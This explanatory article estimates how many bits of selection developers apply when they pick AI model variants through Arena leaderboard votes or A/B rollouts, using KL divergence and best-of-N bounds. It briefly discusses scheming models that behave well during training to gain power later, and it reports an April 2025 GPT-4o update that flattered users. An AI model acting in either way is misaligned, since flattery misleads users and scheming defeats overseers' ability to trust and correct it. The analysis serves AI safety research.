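# How many bits of selection leaderboards and A/B rollouts apply to AI models

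## Choosing among model variants, and measuring the choice in bits

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. Near the end of training, the developer usually has several versions of the model and must pick one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation as very common. The versions come from slightly different final stages of training, and each does better than the others on some tasks, but overall they perform about equally well. A clear lead in one prominent test can then decide which version the developer releases.

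Picking one version of a model and dropping the rest is a form of selection, and we can estimate its strength. A *variant* is one candidate version of a model. It may be a checkpoint (a copy of the weights from some point in training), a fine-tune (a copy trained further on particular data) or a configuration (the same weights with, say, different standing instructions). In a *selection round*, a developer compares a set of variants and keeps one.

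### Votes and live tests

Developers can put variants before the public in two main ways. One is a leaderboard based on votes, and the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Anyone can type a request on its website and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

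Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. The method gives each AI model a number, and the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. These ratings correct for the strength of opponents, whereas a plain win percentage would favour a model that had faced weak ones. They also make it possible to compare two models that have never been paired. The rescaled rating is the model's *Arena score*.

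Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, allows a developer to test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels, including multiple variants before a release. Each model stays until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000, typically more) or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and takes the model off the site. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 models in 2025. Arena lists only models open to the public on the leaderboard, and it treats a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. These limits on publication do not weaken the selection, because the developer still learns which variant voters preferred.

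The other way to choose a variant is an *A/B rollout*. The developer gives a new variant to a random share of its users, leaves everyone else on the current model, and compares the two groups. If certain metrics improve, everybody gets the new variant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this worked for ChatGPT. A candidate first went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, and safety checks. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

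These numbers can outweigh other evidence. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the behaviour of a new variant of GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's main model, was slightly off. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Within days the company had to withdraw it because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's release checks had not included a test for this trait.

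A leaderboard lets a developer compare many variants at once, while a basic A/B rollout compares one new model with the model already in service. In both cases, the developer chooses one model to deploy from a set of candidates.

### Counting by halves

Bits measure the strength of such a choice. One *bit of selection* halves the set of possibilities. Picking one of eight equally likely variants takes three bits, because the developer halves the set three times, from eight to four to two to one. Picking one of 1,024 takes ten. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of variants, which is also the most that a single round can supply.

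Bits can also measure selection in evolution and hiring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives an example from evolution in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have sixteen offspring and only two survive to breed, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, gives an example from hiring, where finding someone in the top 1/32 of the population in writing skill takes five bits of search. Wentworth's main point is that getting k bits from selection requires looking at about 2^k candidates, so each further bit doubles the work. Twenty bits would take about a million candidates, which is conceivable for job applicants but hard to imagine for variants of a language model.

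Bits measure how far a choice narrows the field, not how much it improves the result. Picking one of eight identical copies of a model would still count as three bits of selection, but users would get the same model whichever copy the developer picked. The effect of a choice therefore depends on how much the variants differ, and in what ways, as well as on the number of bits.

### Optimization as a small target

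Yudkowsky set out a general way to grade an outcome by its rarity in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). All possible outcomes are ranked from worst to best. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one that came about. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, or one quarter, so the result is two bits. Achieving the best of the eight gives three bits, which is also the number of times eight must be halved to reach one.

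One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and depends mostly on the size of the space one assumes. The first objection matters little here, because each variant is a trial and the number of variants is known or can be estimated. The second is more serious. A developer that keeps the best of eight variants has hit a one-in-eight target within its own pool. Measured against all possible settings of the weights, the released model is far rarer and worth far more bits, but training accounts for the difference. Every figure for selection among variants is therefore relative to a baseline, and the natural baseline is the model the developer would have released by picking from the pool at random.

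### KL divergence, bits and nats

Real choices are seldom as clean as one in eight. Votes are noisy, and the best variant may win only some of the time. To handle such partial selection one needs a measure that compares probabilities, and the standard one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

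Here x runs over the possible results, Q(x) is the probability of a result without selection, and P(x) is its probability with selection. The logarithm log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) expresses in bits how much more or less likely selection made a result. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by P(x). It is zero when selection changes nothing and positive otherwise. Many AI researchers call it a "distance", which is a little loose because it is not symmetric (swapping P and Q generally gives a different number).

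Without selection, each of the eight variants has probability 1/8. If the developer always picks the best one, that variant's probability rises to 1 and the formula gives log₂ 8, or three bits. If the developer picks the best one only half the time, and the other seven share the remaining probability equally, the formula gives about 0.6 bits, a fifth as many.

Population geneticists measure natural selection with the same formula. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the distribution of genotypes under selection with the distribution that mutation and chance alone would produce. Selection supplies two bits when it fixes one particular letter of DNA out of four, and less than one bit when it only makes the better of two gene versions more common. Hledík and colleagues trace the question of how fast selection can accumulate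 information to the geneticist Motoo Kimura.

KL divergences also add up when choices are independent, so a year's selection can be given as one total. If a developer picks one of eight variants in spring and, separately, one of four in autumn, the first choice is three bits and the second is two, for a total of five.

Machine learning papers often use the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm, which gives results in *nats*. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an experiment in which a program picked the best of up to 60,000 answers from a language model, and puts the KL divergence at about 10 nats (about 14.4 bits).

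### Selection and gradient training

Picking the highest-scoring of N candidates is called *best-of-N*. The candidates were single answers from one model in the experiment just mentioned, but in a selection round they are whole models. Either way, the procedure changes no weights and can only return a candidate that was already in the pool.

Gradient training changes the weights themselves. The form most relevant to this comparison is *reinforcement learning* (RL) fine-tuning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Each attempt and its reward is called an *episode*. Training repeats this cycle many times, and each adjustment builds on the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that, without a constraint keeping the model close to its starting point, these repeated adjustments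 made the KL divergence from the starting model grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, because the search stays close to the starting point. Developers monitor the divergence during RL training because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

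Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two KL figures to judge which process is stronger. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without improving anything, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. For model variants, the two figures also measure shifts in different distributions. The KL figures for RL describe how a model's distribution over *texts* has shifted, while a selection round shifts the distribution over *which model* the developer releases.

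User feedback can serve both gradient training and selection. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in RL, which is training, and also looked at such ratings in the A/B test before release, which is selection. Leaderboard data can also serve both purposes. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on varying amounts of Arena data and raised their win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains like this come from training, even though the data came from a leaderboard, so they should not count toward the bits applied in selection rounds.

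### What the estimate needs

The number of bits matters because of a dispute about *schemers*, models that behave well during training and testing in order to gain power later. Arguments about whether AI development will produce them mostly concern gradient training, and some are already stated in bits. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), imagines that scheming goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to one, a ratio made up for illustration, and notes that if each gradient step supplies at least one bit of selection, a hundred extra steps could overcome it. Choosing among finished models could also make schemers more or less common, and past discussion has neglected this route, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). How much the route matters depends partly on whether it supplies, say, five bits a year or five thousand.

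Four quantities go into the estimate:

- the upper bound on the bits in one selection round, which depends on the number of variants
- the loss to noise, since votes and usage metrics are imperfect and the variants may differ very little
- the number of selection rounds in a year, along with the number of variants in each
- a figure for RL fine-tuning, so that the annual total has something to stand against

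## Why picking the best of N variants supplies at most log2 N bits

The limit on one selection round follows from the formula for KL divergence. A random pick gives each of the N variants a probability of 1/N, and no probability can exceed 1. The comparison can therefore multiply a variant's probability by at most N, so each logarithm in the formula is at most log₂ N. The divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most log₂ N. It equals log₂ N only when the comparison makes it certain which variant the developer keeps.

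This limit is the same whether the developer relies on votes, usage metrics or staff opinion. Choosing between two variants supplies at most one bit, even with a million votes. For the 27 variants that Meta tested before Llama 4, the limit is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits.

### The winner compared with a typical variant

So far we have treated the pool of N variants as fixed. But these variants are only a sample of those the developer's methods could have produced, so we can also ask how the winner differs, on average, from a single variant made by the same methods.

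Suppose scores vary continuously, so that ties do not occur. Let f(x) be the probability density of the score x among all the variants the developer could have made, and let F(x) be the share of them that score below x. For the winner to have score x, one of the N variants must score x and the other N − 1 must score lower. Any of the N could be the winner, so the density of the winning score is

N · F(x)^(N−1) · f(x)

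Dividing by f(x) shows how much more likely selection has made each score: N · F(x)^(N−1) times. This ratio depends only on F(x), the variant's percentile, which we can call u. The KL divergence in nats is the average, over winners, of ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Among winners, u has density N·u^(N−1), and the average of ln u works out to −1/N. The result is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

The formula is the same whatever the shape of the score distribution. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives it by converting scores to a standard scale that preserves their order. The figure of about 10 nats for the best of 60,000 answers follows from the formula, since ln 60,000 is about 11 and the correction subtracts almost exactly 1.

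Picking the best of N variants supplies fewer than log₂ N bits. The shortfall is 0.72 bits for two variants and approaches 1.44 bits (one nat) for large pools. It arises because the best variant in a weak pool may be mediocre. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-N as roughly equivalent to taking the top 1/N of the distribution. A developer that always released a random variant from the top 1/N would achieve exactly log₂ N bits. But with 27 variants, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the top 1/27, and the developer then releases a variant from below that range.

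Choosing between two variants takes one bit, but the winner's distribution differs from a random variant's by only 0.28 bits. One time in four, both variants are below the median, so the winner is too.

A developer could close the gap by fixing a standard in advance and building variants until one meets it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues analyse this procedure for single answers in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025). If one candidate in N meets the standard, the KL divergence is exactly ln N nats. The search takes N attempts on average, but an unlucky developer may need many more.

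Both numbers are correct. The log₂ N figure compares the winner with a random pick from its own pool, and the KL formula compares it with a random variant from everything the developer could have made. The log₂ N figure is larger, so it is the safer upper bound.

### When candidates are identical

Researchers long quoted ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that gives a good answer or a bad one with equal probability. Best-of-N returns the bad answer only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. Selection can therefore do no more than turn an even chance of a good answer into near certainty, which is worth one bit, however large N is. The true divergence is 0.99 bits at N = 10 and still one bit at N = 1,000, while the formula gives 2.02 and 8.5 bits.

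The formula is wrong here because it holds only when every draw has a distinct rank. When several draws are identical, choosing among them makes no difference to the result, but the formula still counts that choice as selection. Mroueh's proof makes this precise with the data processing inequality from information theory, by which merging distinct outcomes can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

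Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no single outcome has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. The formula is therefore accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats. When there are L equally likely outcomes, the true divergence stops rising once N reaches about L. OpenAI's article had stated the formula as exact, but only for distributions with no "point masses", meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability.

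A developer might build 27 variants from only two training recipes. Separately trained variants almost never have exactly the same weights, but those from the same recipe might behave alike in every way that users notice. Picking one of the 27 would then decide only which recipe reaches the public, which is at most one bit.

The limit also falls when the developer only leans towards high scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study "soft" best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher scores more weight. A parameter β sets how strongly scores count. With scores expressed as percentiles from 0 to 1, they prove that the KL divergence is at most

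ln( N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−β)) ) nats

At β = 2, a candidate at the top is about seven times as likely to be picked as one at the bottom. For 27 candidates the bound is 2.6 bits, below the 3.37 bits that the formula allows for a strict choice. Adding candidates barely raises the bound, because it can never exceed β nats, which is 2.9 bits here. For a strict choice the bound returns to ln N nats, so the result of Beirami and colleagues is still tighter there.

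### How far ahead the winner is

How much better the winner scores depends on the shape of the score distribution, and the usual assumption is a normal distribution (a bell curve). The *expected lead* is the average score of the best of N, measured in standard deviations above the mean. We calculate it by multiplying the winner's density, given above, by the score x and integrating.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the average gap between the highest and lowest of N normal draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the expected lead is half that gap. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates this lead as (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for N from 2 to 100 million. The table uses Cook's values for 2, 10 and 50, and the formula for 27 and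 1,000.

| Variants N | Upper limit log₂ N (bits) | KL formula (bits) | Expected lead (standard deviations) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 3.37 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 4.23 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The last column is a simple upper bound on the lead, and it shows how slowly the lead grows. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives it as a special case of a general method. Take scores with a standard deviation of 1 and any positive number s. The quantity e^(s·max), where max is the highest score, is one of the N quantities e^(s·score), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each of these averages e^(s²/2) for normal scores, so the average of e^(s·max) is at most N·e^(s²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, e raised to s times the average maximum is no larger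 than this. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

expected lead ≤ (ln N)/s + s/2

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 ln N), and there it equals √(2 ln N).

To double this bound on the lead, a developer has to raise N to the fourth power, for example from 10 variants to 10,000. The actual lead grows a little faster than the bound at these sizes, but still slowly. If the true Arena scores of a developer's variants had a standard deviation of five points, the best of 27 would be about ten points above average and the best of 1,000 about sixteen, so 37 times as many variants would raise the lead by about 60%. This assumes that the developer can see the true scores. Noise in real votes reduces both the lead and the bits.

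Mroueh shows that if scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the lead is at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, where KL is the KL divergence in nats. For 27 variants the bound is 2.16, much closer to the true lead of 2.00 than the 2.57 in the table. The bound holds for any method of shifting the distribution, including reinforcement learning. When the bound is tight, doubling the lead requires at least four times the KL divergence.

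If variant quality has heavier tails, so that a training run occasionally produces a variant far better than the rest, the best of 27 may be much more than two standard deviations above the mean. Picking it still supplies the same number of bits.

We can also describe the gain as the probability that the winner outscores one new variant made by the same methods. Each of the N + 1 variants is equally likely to be the best, so this probability is N/(N + 1), or 91% for ten original variants and 96% for 27. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound, and ties can make the actual probability lower.

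### Near-duplicate variants

Variants of one model usually share most of their training, so a pool of 27 is rarely 27 independent attempts. Suppose the pool contains three families, each with nine nearly identical variants. Picking one of the 27 takes log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. Choosing the family accounts for log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and choosing within the family accounts for log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so two thirds of the selection goes into a choice that barely affects users.

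Variants can also overlap partially. Suppose three quarters of the variance in scores, across all the variants the developer could have made, comes from features that all 27 share, such as the base model and most of the data. These features shift all 27 scores together, so they don't affect which variant wins. Selection can act only on the remaining quarter of the variance, which has half the original standard deviation, so the expected lead falls from 2.0 standard deviations to 1.0. Four independent variants would give about the same lead, so by this measure the pool's *effective N* is about four, or two bits. Nobel's bound does not require independent scores, so overlap cannot push the expected lead above √(2 ln N).

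Evidence from image recognition suggests that models overlap a good deal. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares 66 image classifiers in 2,145 pairs and examines how many models researchers can try on one test set before the best score becomes misleading. Similar models get the same images right and wrong, so trying another one adds less risk than trying an independent one. One calculation uses models that are wrong on 24.4% of images, where any two are both right or both wrong on at least 85% of images. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 63%. The study is about misleading test scores, but the same reasoning applies to bits of selection, because N similar models amount to fewer than N separate tries.

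The effective N also depends on the trait. Twenty-seven variants might be almost equal in mathematical ability but differ widely in how long or how friendly their answers are. The round would then offer much more real choice in length or friendliness than in mathematical ability.

### When rounds add up

Several small rounds can supply more bits of selection than one large round. Suppose a developer runs three rounds, comparing ten variants in each and building each later round's ten from the previous winner. It builds only 30 variants, but it could make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different sequences of choices, so the three rounds can supply at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. If it had compared all 30 variants in one round, the limit would have been log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits.

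*BOND* (2024) uses the same effect in training. The method trains a model to produce in one try the kind of answer it would otherwise have reached by best-of-N, then starts the next round from the trained model. If a share F(x) of the original answers score below x, the share of best-of-N answers that do is F(x)^N. Taking the best of N again gives F(x)^(N²), the same as the best of N² original answers, and after M rounds the result matches the best of N^M. With N = 2, ten rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024, though each step compares only two answers. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round makes the model only as good as best-of-N from the original, and that going further requires more rounds.

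BOND learns the whole distribution of winning answers and can draw new candidates from it, whereas a developer choosing among models has only one winner per round and must train it further to produce new variants. A closer parallel is a language model that writes a text in blocks, drafting N continuations for each block and continuing from the best. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most the number of blocks (averaged over texts) times (ln N − (N − 1)/N). By the same rule, three rounds of ten variants supply at most 6.1 bits relative to what the developer would have made without selection.

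The gain in score can also add up across rounds. If each round's new variants differ from the last winner by amounts with the same standard deviation, and the improvements combine, three rounds of ten give an expected lead of 3 × 1.54 = 4.6 standard deviations, compared with about 2.0 for a single pool of 30.

More rounds of selection raise the limit only if each round introduces new differences among the variants. Retesting the same ten variants can make the choice more reliable, but the total still can't exceed log₂ 10 bits. Splitting one pool into heats doesn't raise the limit either. If a developer runs three heats of ten and then a final among the three winners, the two stages supply at most log₂ 10 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 30 bits, the same as choosing from all 30 at once.

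Selection from one round can also be lost in later development. If the developer builds its next model from a new base, the earlier winner affects it only through what carries over, such as training data or a recipe. Further training can undo a trait that an earlier round selected. The total bits from a year's rounds are therefore an upper limit on the selection still present in the final model.

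### One choice of model or a choice for every prompt

Most research on best-of-N concerns answers to a single prompt. One version of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest, which is up to six bits of selection per question. Over a thousand questions, the total can reach 6,000 bits.

A developer that compares 64 model variants and releases one also applies up to six bits of selection, but only once. The limit stays at six bits even if the released model answers a billion questions, because the developer makes no further choices. The KL figures in papers on best-of-N answers are per prompt, so they don't measure bits of selection among models.

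Selecting whole models is also less efficient than selecting their parts separately. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with a sequence of independent symbols whose total reward is the average of their individual rewards. One can keep the best of N draws for each symbol, or the best of N whole sequences. The second method becomes inefficient as the sequence gets longer, because high and low rewards average out within it. If rewards are normally distributed and the sequence has 100 symbols, the standard deviation of the average reward is a tenth of that for a single symbol. Keeping the best of 27 draws for each symbol would raise the average reward by 2.0 standard deviations of a single symbol's reward, but keeping the best of 27 whole sequences would raise it by only 0.2.

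A model variant resembles a very long sequence because its score averages over thousands of conversations. Lucky answers to particular prompts mostly cancel out, but a consistent difference, such as flattering users slightly more in every conversation, remains in the average however many conversations the developer tests. A selection round therefore acts mainly on traits that appear throughout a model's behaviour.

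## How noisy votes and small differences reduce a leaderboard's bits

Choosing the best of 27 variants applies the full 4.75 bits of selection only if the developer knows which one is best. A leaderboard estimates each variant's rating from a limited number of votes, so it can easily misorder close variants. The number of bits it actually applies depends on how far apart the variants really are and how many votes each one gets.

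### From a vote to a rating

If two AI models have Bradley–Terry strengths ξᵢ and ξⱼ, model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξⱼ − ξᵢ))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The difference ξᵢ − ξⱼ is the natural logarithm of the odds that model i beats model j. The site finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, giving less weight to votes on pairs that it showed more often (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

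Arena then converts the strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. On that scale a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes. One unit of ξ is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and a model with a lead of D points wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point lead means a 91% win rate, and a 100-point lead means 64%. A 10-point lead means only 51.4%, or 514 wins and 486 losses in a thousand votes without ties.

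At first the site also calculated ratings with the Elo method, which updates both ratings after every game. The ratings varied considerably, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that launched the site. LMSYS steadied them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and recalculating each time. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings.

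### How much one vote reveals

Take two variants ten points apart, and a developer with no idea which is better. Each vote between them gives the right answer with probability 0.514 and the wrong one with probability 0.486. In information theory this is a *noisy channel*, a line that sometimes garbles the message. Its *capacity* is the most information that one use of the line can carry on average:

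capacity = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy H measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome. It is one bit at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. A vote that was always right would carry one bit, while one that is right 51.4% of the time carries about 0.0006 bits.

The figure is so small because capacity is about 2δ² nats, where δ = p − ½ is the distance from even odds. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies the same quantity as the KL divergence between a slightly biased coin and a fair one, and proves that it lies between 2δ² and 2.25δ² nats for δ up to a quarter. Halving the gap between two variants therefore cuts the information in each vote to about a quarter. At a gap of 100 points, a vote carries 0.057 bits, almost a hundred times as much as at ten points.

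Dividing one bit by 0.0006 gives about 1,700 votes, but that many would not settle which variant is better. Capacity is the most information a sender can transmit by coding messages cleverly, and voters only repeat the same noisy comparison. After 1,700 direct votes, the better of two variants ten points apart would be ahead 88% of the time. Lee uses the usual statistical standard, a 90% chance of detecting the difference in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, which takes about 2.63/δ² votes, or 12,700 for a ten-point gap.

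Lee also finds that a cleverer choice of prompts cannot reduce the number when every kind of prompt is about equally informative, as was the case for most of the comparisons in Lee's data. The best plan is then to sample prompts in their natural proportions. Curated question sets did separate models better, because results varied less from one prompt to the next, but a developer cannot curate what Arena's visitors type.

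### The standard error of a rating

Arena includes at least one public model in every battle, so two unreleased variants never compete directly. Their developer has to compare the ratings each one got against public models.

The error in such a rating follows from the variance of a win rate. If a variant wins a share p of n votes against opponents with well-established ratings, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The log-odds of winning change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p does, so their variance is 1/(n·p(1 − p)). Against evenly matched opponents p is ½ and the variance is 4/n. The standard error is the square root, 2/√n, and multiplying by 174 converts it to points:

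standard error ≈ 347/√n points

The error is 11 points at 1,000 votes, Arena's stated minimum, and 6 points at 3,000. Halving it takes four times as many votes.

Arena's published intervals agree well with the formula. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the formula predicts ±24 points for a model with 819 votes, ±10 for one with 4,273 and ±5 for one with 20,779. Arena lists ±21, ±10 and ±5.

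When a developer compares two variants that have 1,000 votes each, the errors in both ratings combine to give the difference a standard error of 15.5 points. If one variant is ten points better, it gets the higher rating 74% of the time. Having people vote directly between the two would raise that to 82% with 1,000 votes in total.

### Reliability and the breeder's equation

A variant's measured score is its true score plus noise. If the true scores in the pool have a standard deviation of σ points, the *reliability* of the measured scores is

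ρ² = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. It describes the pool as well as the votes, since the same number of votes gives high reliability when the variants differ a lot and low reliability when they barely differ.

Animal breeders face the same problem. A cow's milk yield depends partly on her genes and partly on feed, weather and luck, and her calves inherit only the genes. The *breeder's equation* predicts the result of breeding from the best cows:

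R = h² · S

S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the herd average, R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variance that comes from genes. For a leaderboard, S is the winner's measured lead over the average variant, R is its true lead, and ρ² replaces h².

Let i be the expected lead of the best of N, in standard deviations, which is 2.0 for 27 variants. Noise spreads out the measured scores, so their standard deviation is σ/ρ and the winner's measured lead is i·σ/ρ. Multiplying by ρ² gives

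true lead = ρ · i · σ

Without noise the lead would be i·σ, so noise multiplies the gain from selection by ρ.

To convert the lead into bits, we can use Mroueh's result that a lead of L standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least L²/2 nats. Noise reduces L from i to ρ·i, so the required divergence falls by a factor of ρ²:

bits about true quality ≈ ρ² · i² / (2 ln 2)

Evolution can serve as a model for this kind of loss. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that collects results from population genetics, treats natural selection as a channel from the environment to the population and separates three kinds of randomness. Mutation changes what goes into the channel. Genetic drift, the luck of which organisms reproduce, adds noise in transmission. "Readout noise" arises because selection acts on an organism's visible traits, which reflect its genes imperfectly.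 Noise in votes is readout noise, and drift has no counterpart here because the developer releases an exact copy of the variant it chose.

### The case of 27 variants

Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of five points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The standard error is 11 points, so ρ², the squared correlation between true and measured scores, is 25/(25 + 121), or about 0.17, and ρ is about 0.41. The winner is then about four points better than the average variant, instead of ten with perfect measurement, and users would prefer it to an average variant 50.6% of the time. Its measured lead averages 24 points, of which 20 are luck.

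The bits fall by a larger factor than the lead does. A noise-free lead of two standard deviations corresponds to 2² / (2 ln 2), or 2.9 bits, and multiplying that by 0.17 gives 0.5 bits. The noise-free figure is lower than the 3.37 bits that the KL formula gives for 27 variants because it counts only the rise in average quality. The KL formula also counts the fact that winners vary less than ordinary variants. Including this second effect would add less than a tenth to any of the noisy cases below.

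| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Standard error (points) | ρ² | Winner's true lead (points) | Bits about true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11.0 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 6.3 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 0.45 | 13.5 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.71 | 16.9 | 2.1 |

Doubling the standard deviation of true scores, σ, helps slightly more than tripling the votes, n, because ρ² depends on σ² times n, which rises fourfold in the first case and threefold in the second. If σ were only two points, 1,000 votes per variant would leave about 0.1 bits. For ρ² to reach one half, the developer needs about 4,800 votes per variant when σ is five points and 1,200 when it is ten.

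The developer picks one model out of 27 in every case, so the choice takes 4.75 bits. But with 1,000 votes and a five-point spread, most of those bits come from luck in the votes, which favours no particular trait.

When votes are scarce, testing fewer variants can make selection stronger. In the first noisy case the developer uses 27,000 votes. Dividing them among only ten variants, at 2,700 votes each, would raise ρ² to 0.36. The expected lead of the best variant would fall from 2.0 to 1.54 standard deviations, but the winner would be 4.6 points above average instead of 4.1. The selection would amount to 0.6 bits instead of 0.5.

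Fruit of Preterition also calculates how much information the votes give about all 27 variants together, using the standard formula for a channel with normally distributed signal and noise, ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance). With a spread of five points and an error of 11, each rating carries 0.14 bits about its variant's true score. The total for the pool is 3.7 bits, several times the 0.5 bits that reach the released model, because most of the information is about variants that the developer then drops.

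### How rough the estimate is

These figures assume that true scores and noise both follow a bell curve, that every variant gets the same number of votes, and that each variant faces opponents of its own strength whose ratings are known exactly. Votes from uneven matches provide less information. For example, a variant wins 76% of the time against opponents rated 200 points lower, and each of those votes provides about 73% as much information as a vote from an even match.

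The formula for the standard error also treats votes as independent coin flips. In Arena's public data, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found 1.71 times the variance expected from such flips in votes from 2023–24 and 1.13 times in votes from 2025. In the case with ρ² = 0.17, these factors would lower ρ² to 0.11 and 0.15. Arena's own intervals allow for some of this extra variance because Chiang and colleagues chose a "sandwich" estimate of the error, which remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right.

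Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, which shrinks the gaps between ratings but also shrinks the errors, so ties matter less than the smaller gaps alone would suggest. Arena also publishes a version of the table that excludes ties. It has about a quarter fewer votes, its leading models are roughly a quarter further apart, and its intervals are about a third wider. With a quarter of votes tied, ρ² in the same case would be 0.22 if the five-point spread refers to scores that include ties, and 0.13 if it refers to scores that exclude them.

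A more basic problem is that a single rating per model may not predict how versions of the same model fare against each other. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes by comparing each pair's direct results with what the two models' ratings implied. When the pair were versions of one model, the votes were as one-sided as the Bradley–Terry model would predict from a rating gap 37% larger. For example, the ratings implied that one version of Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating another, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Versions of one model also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models.

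An old idea from the psychology of choice would explain both findings. When two answers are nearly identical, the voter has only a few details to compare. A voter who sees no difference declares a tie. Otherwise the better detail decides the vote, and personal taste matters less than it does when the answers are of different kinds. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger for models whose answers had similar wording or formatting. The size of the effect is uncertain. It fell to 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues kept ties in the analysis, and in the 2025 data it was 1.24, with an interval that included no effect.

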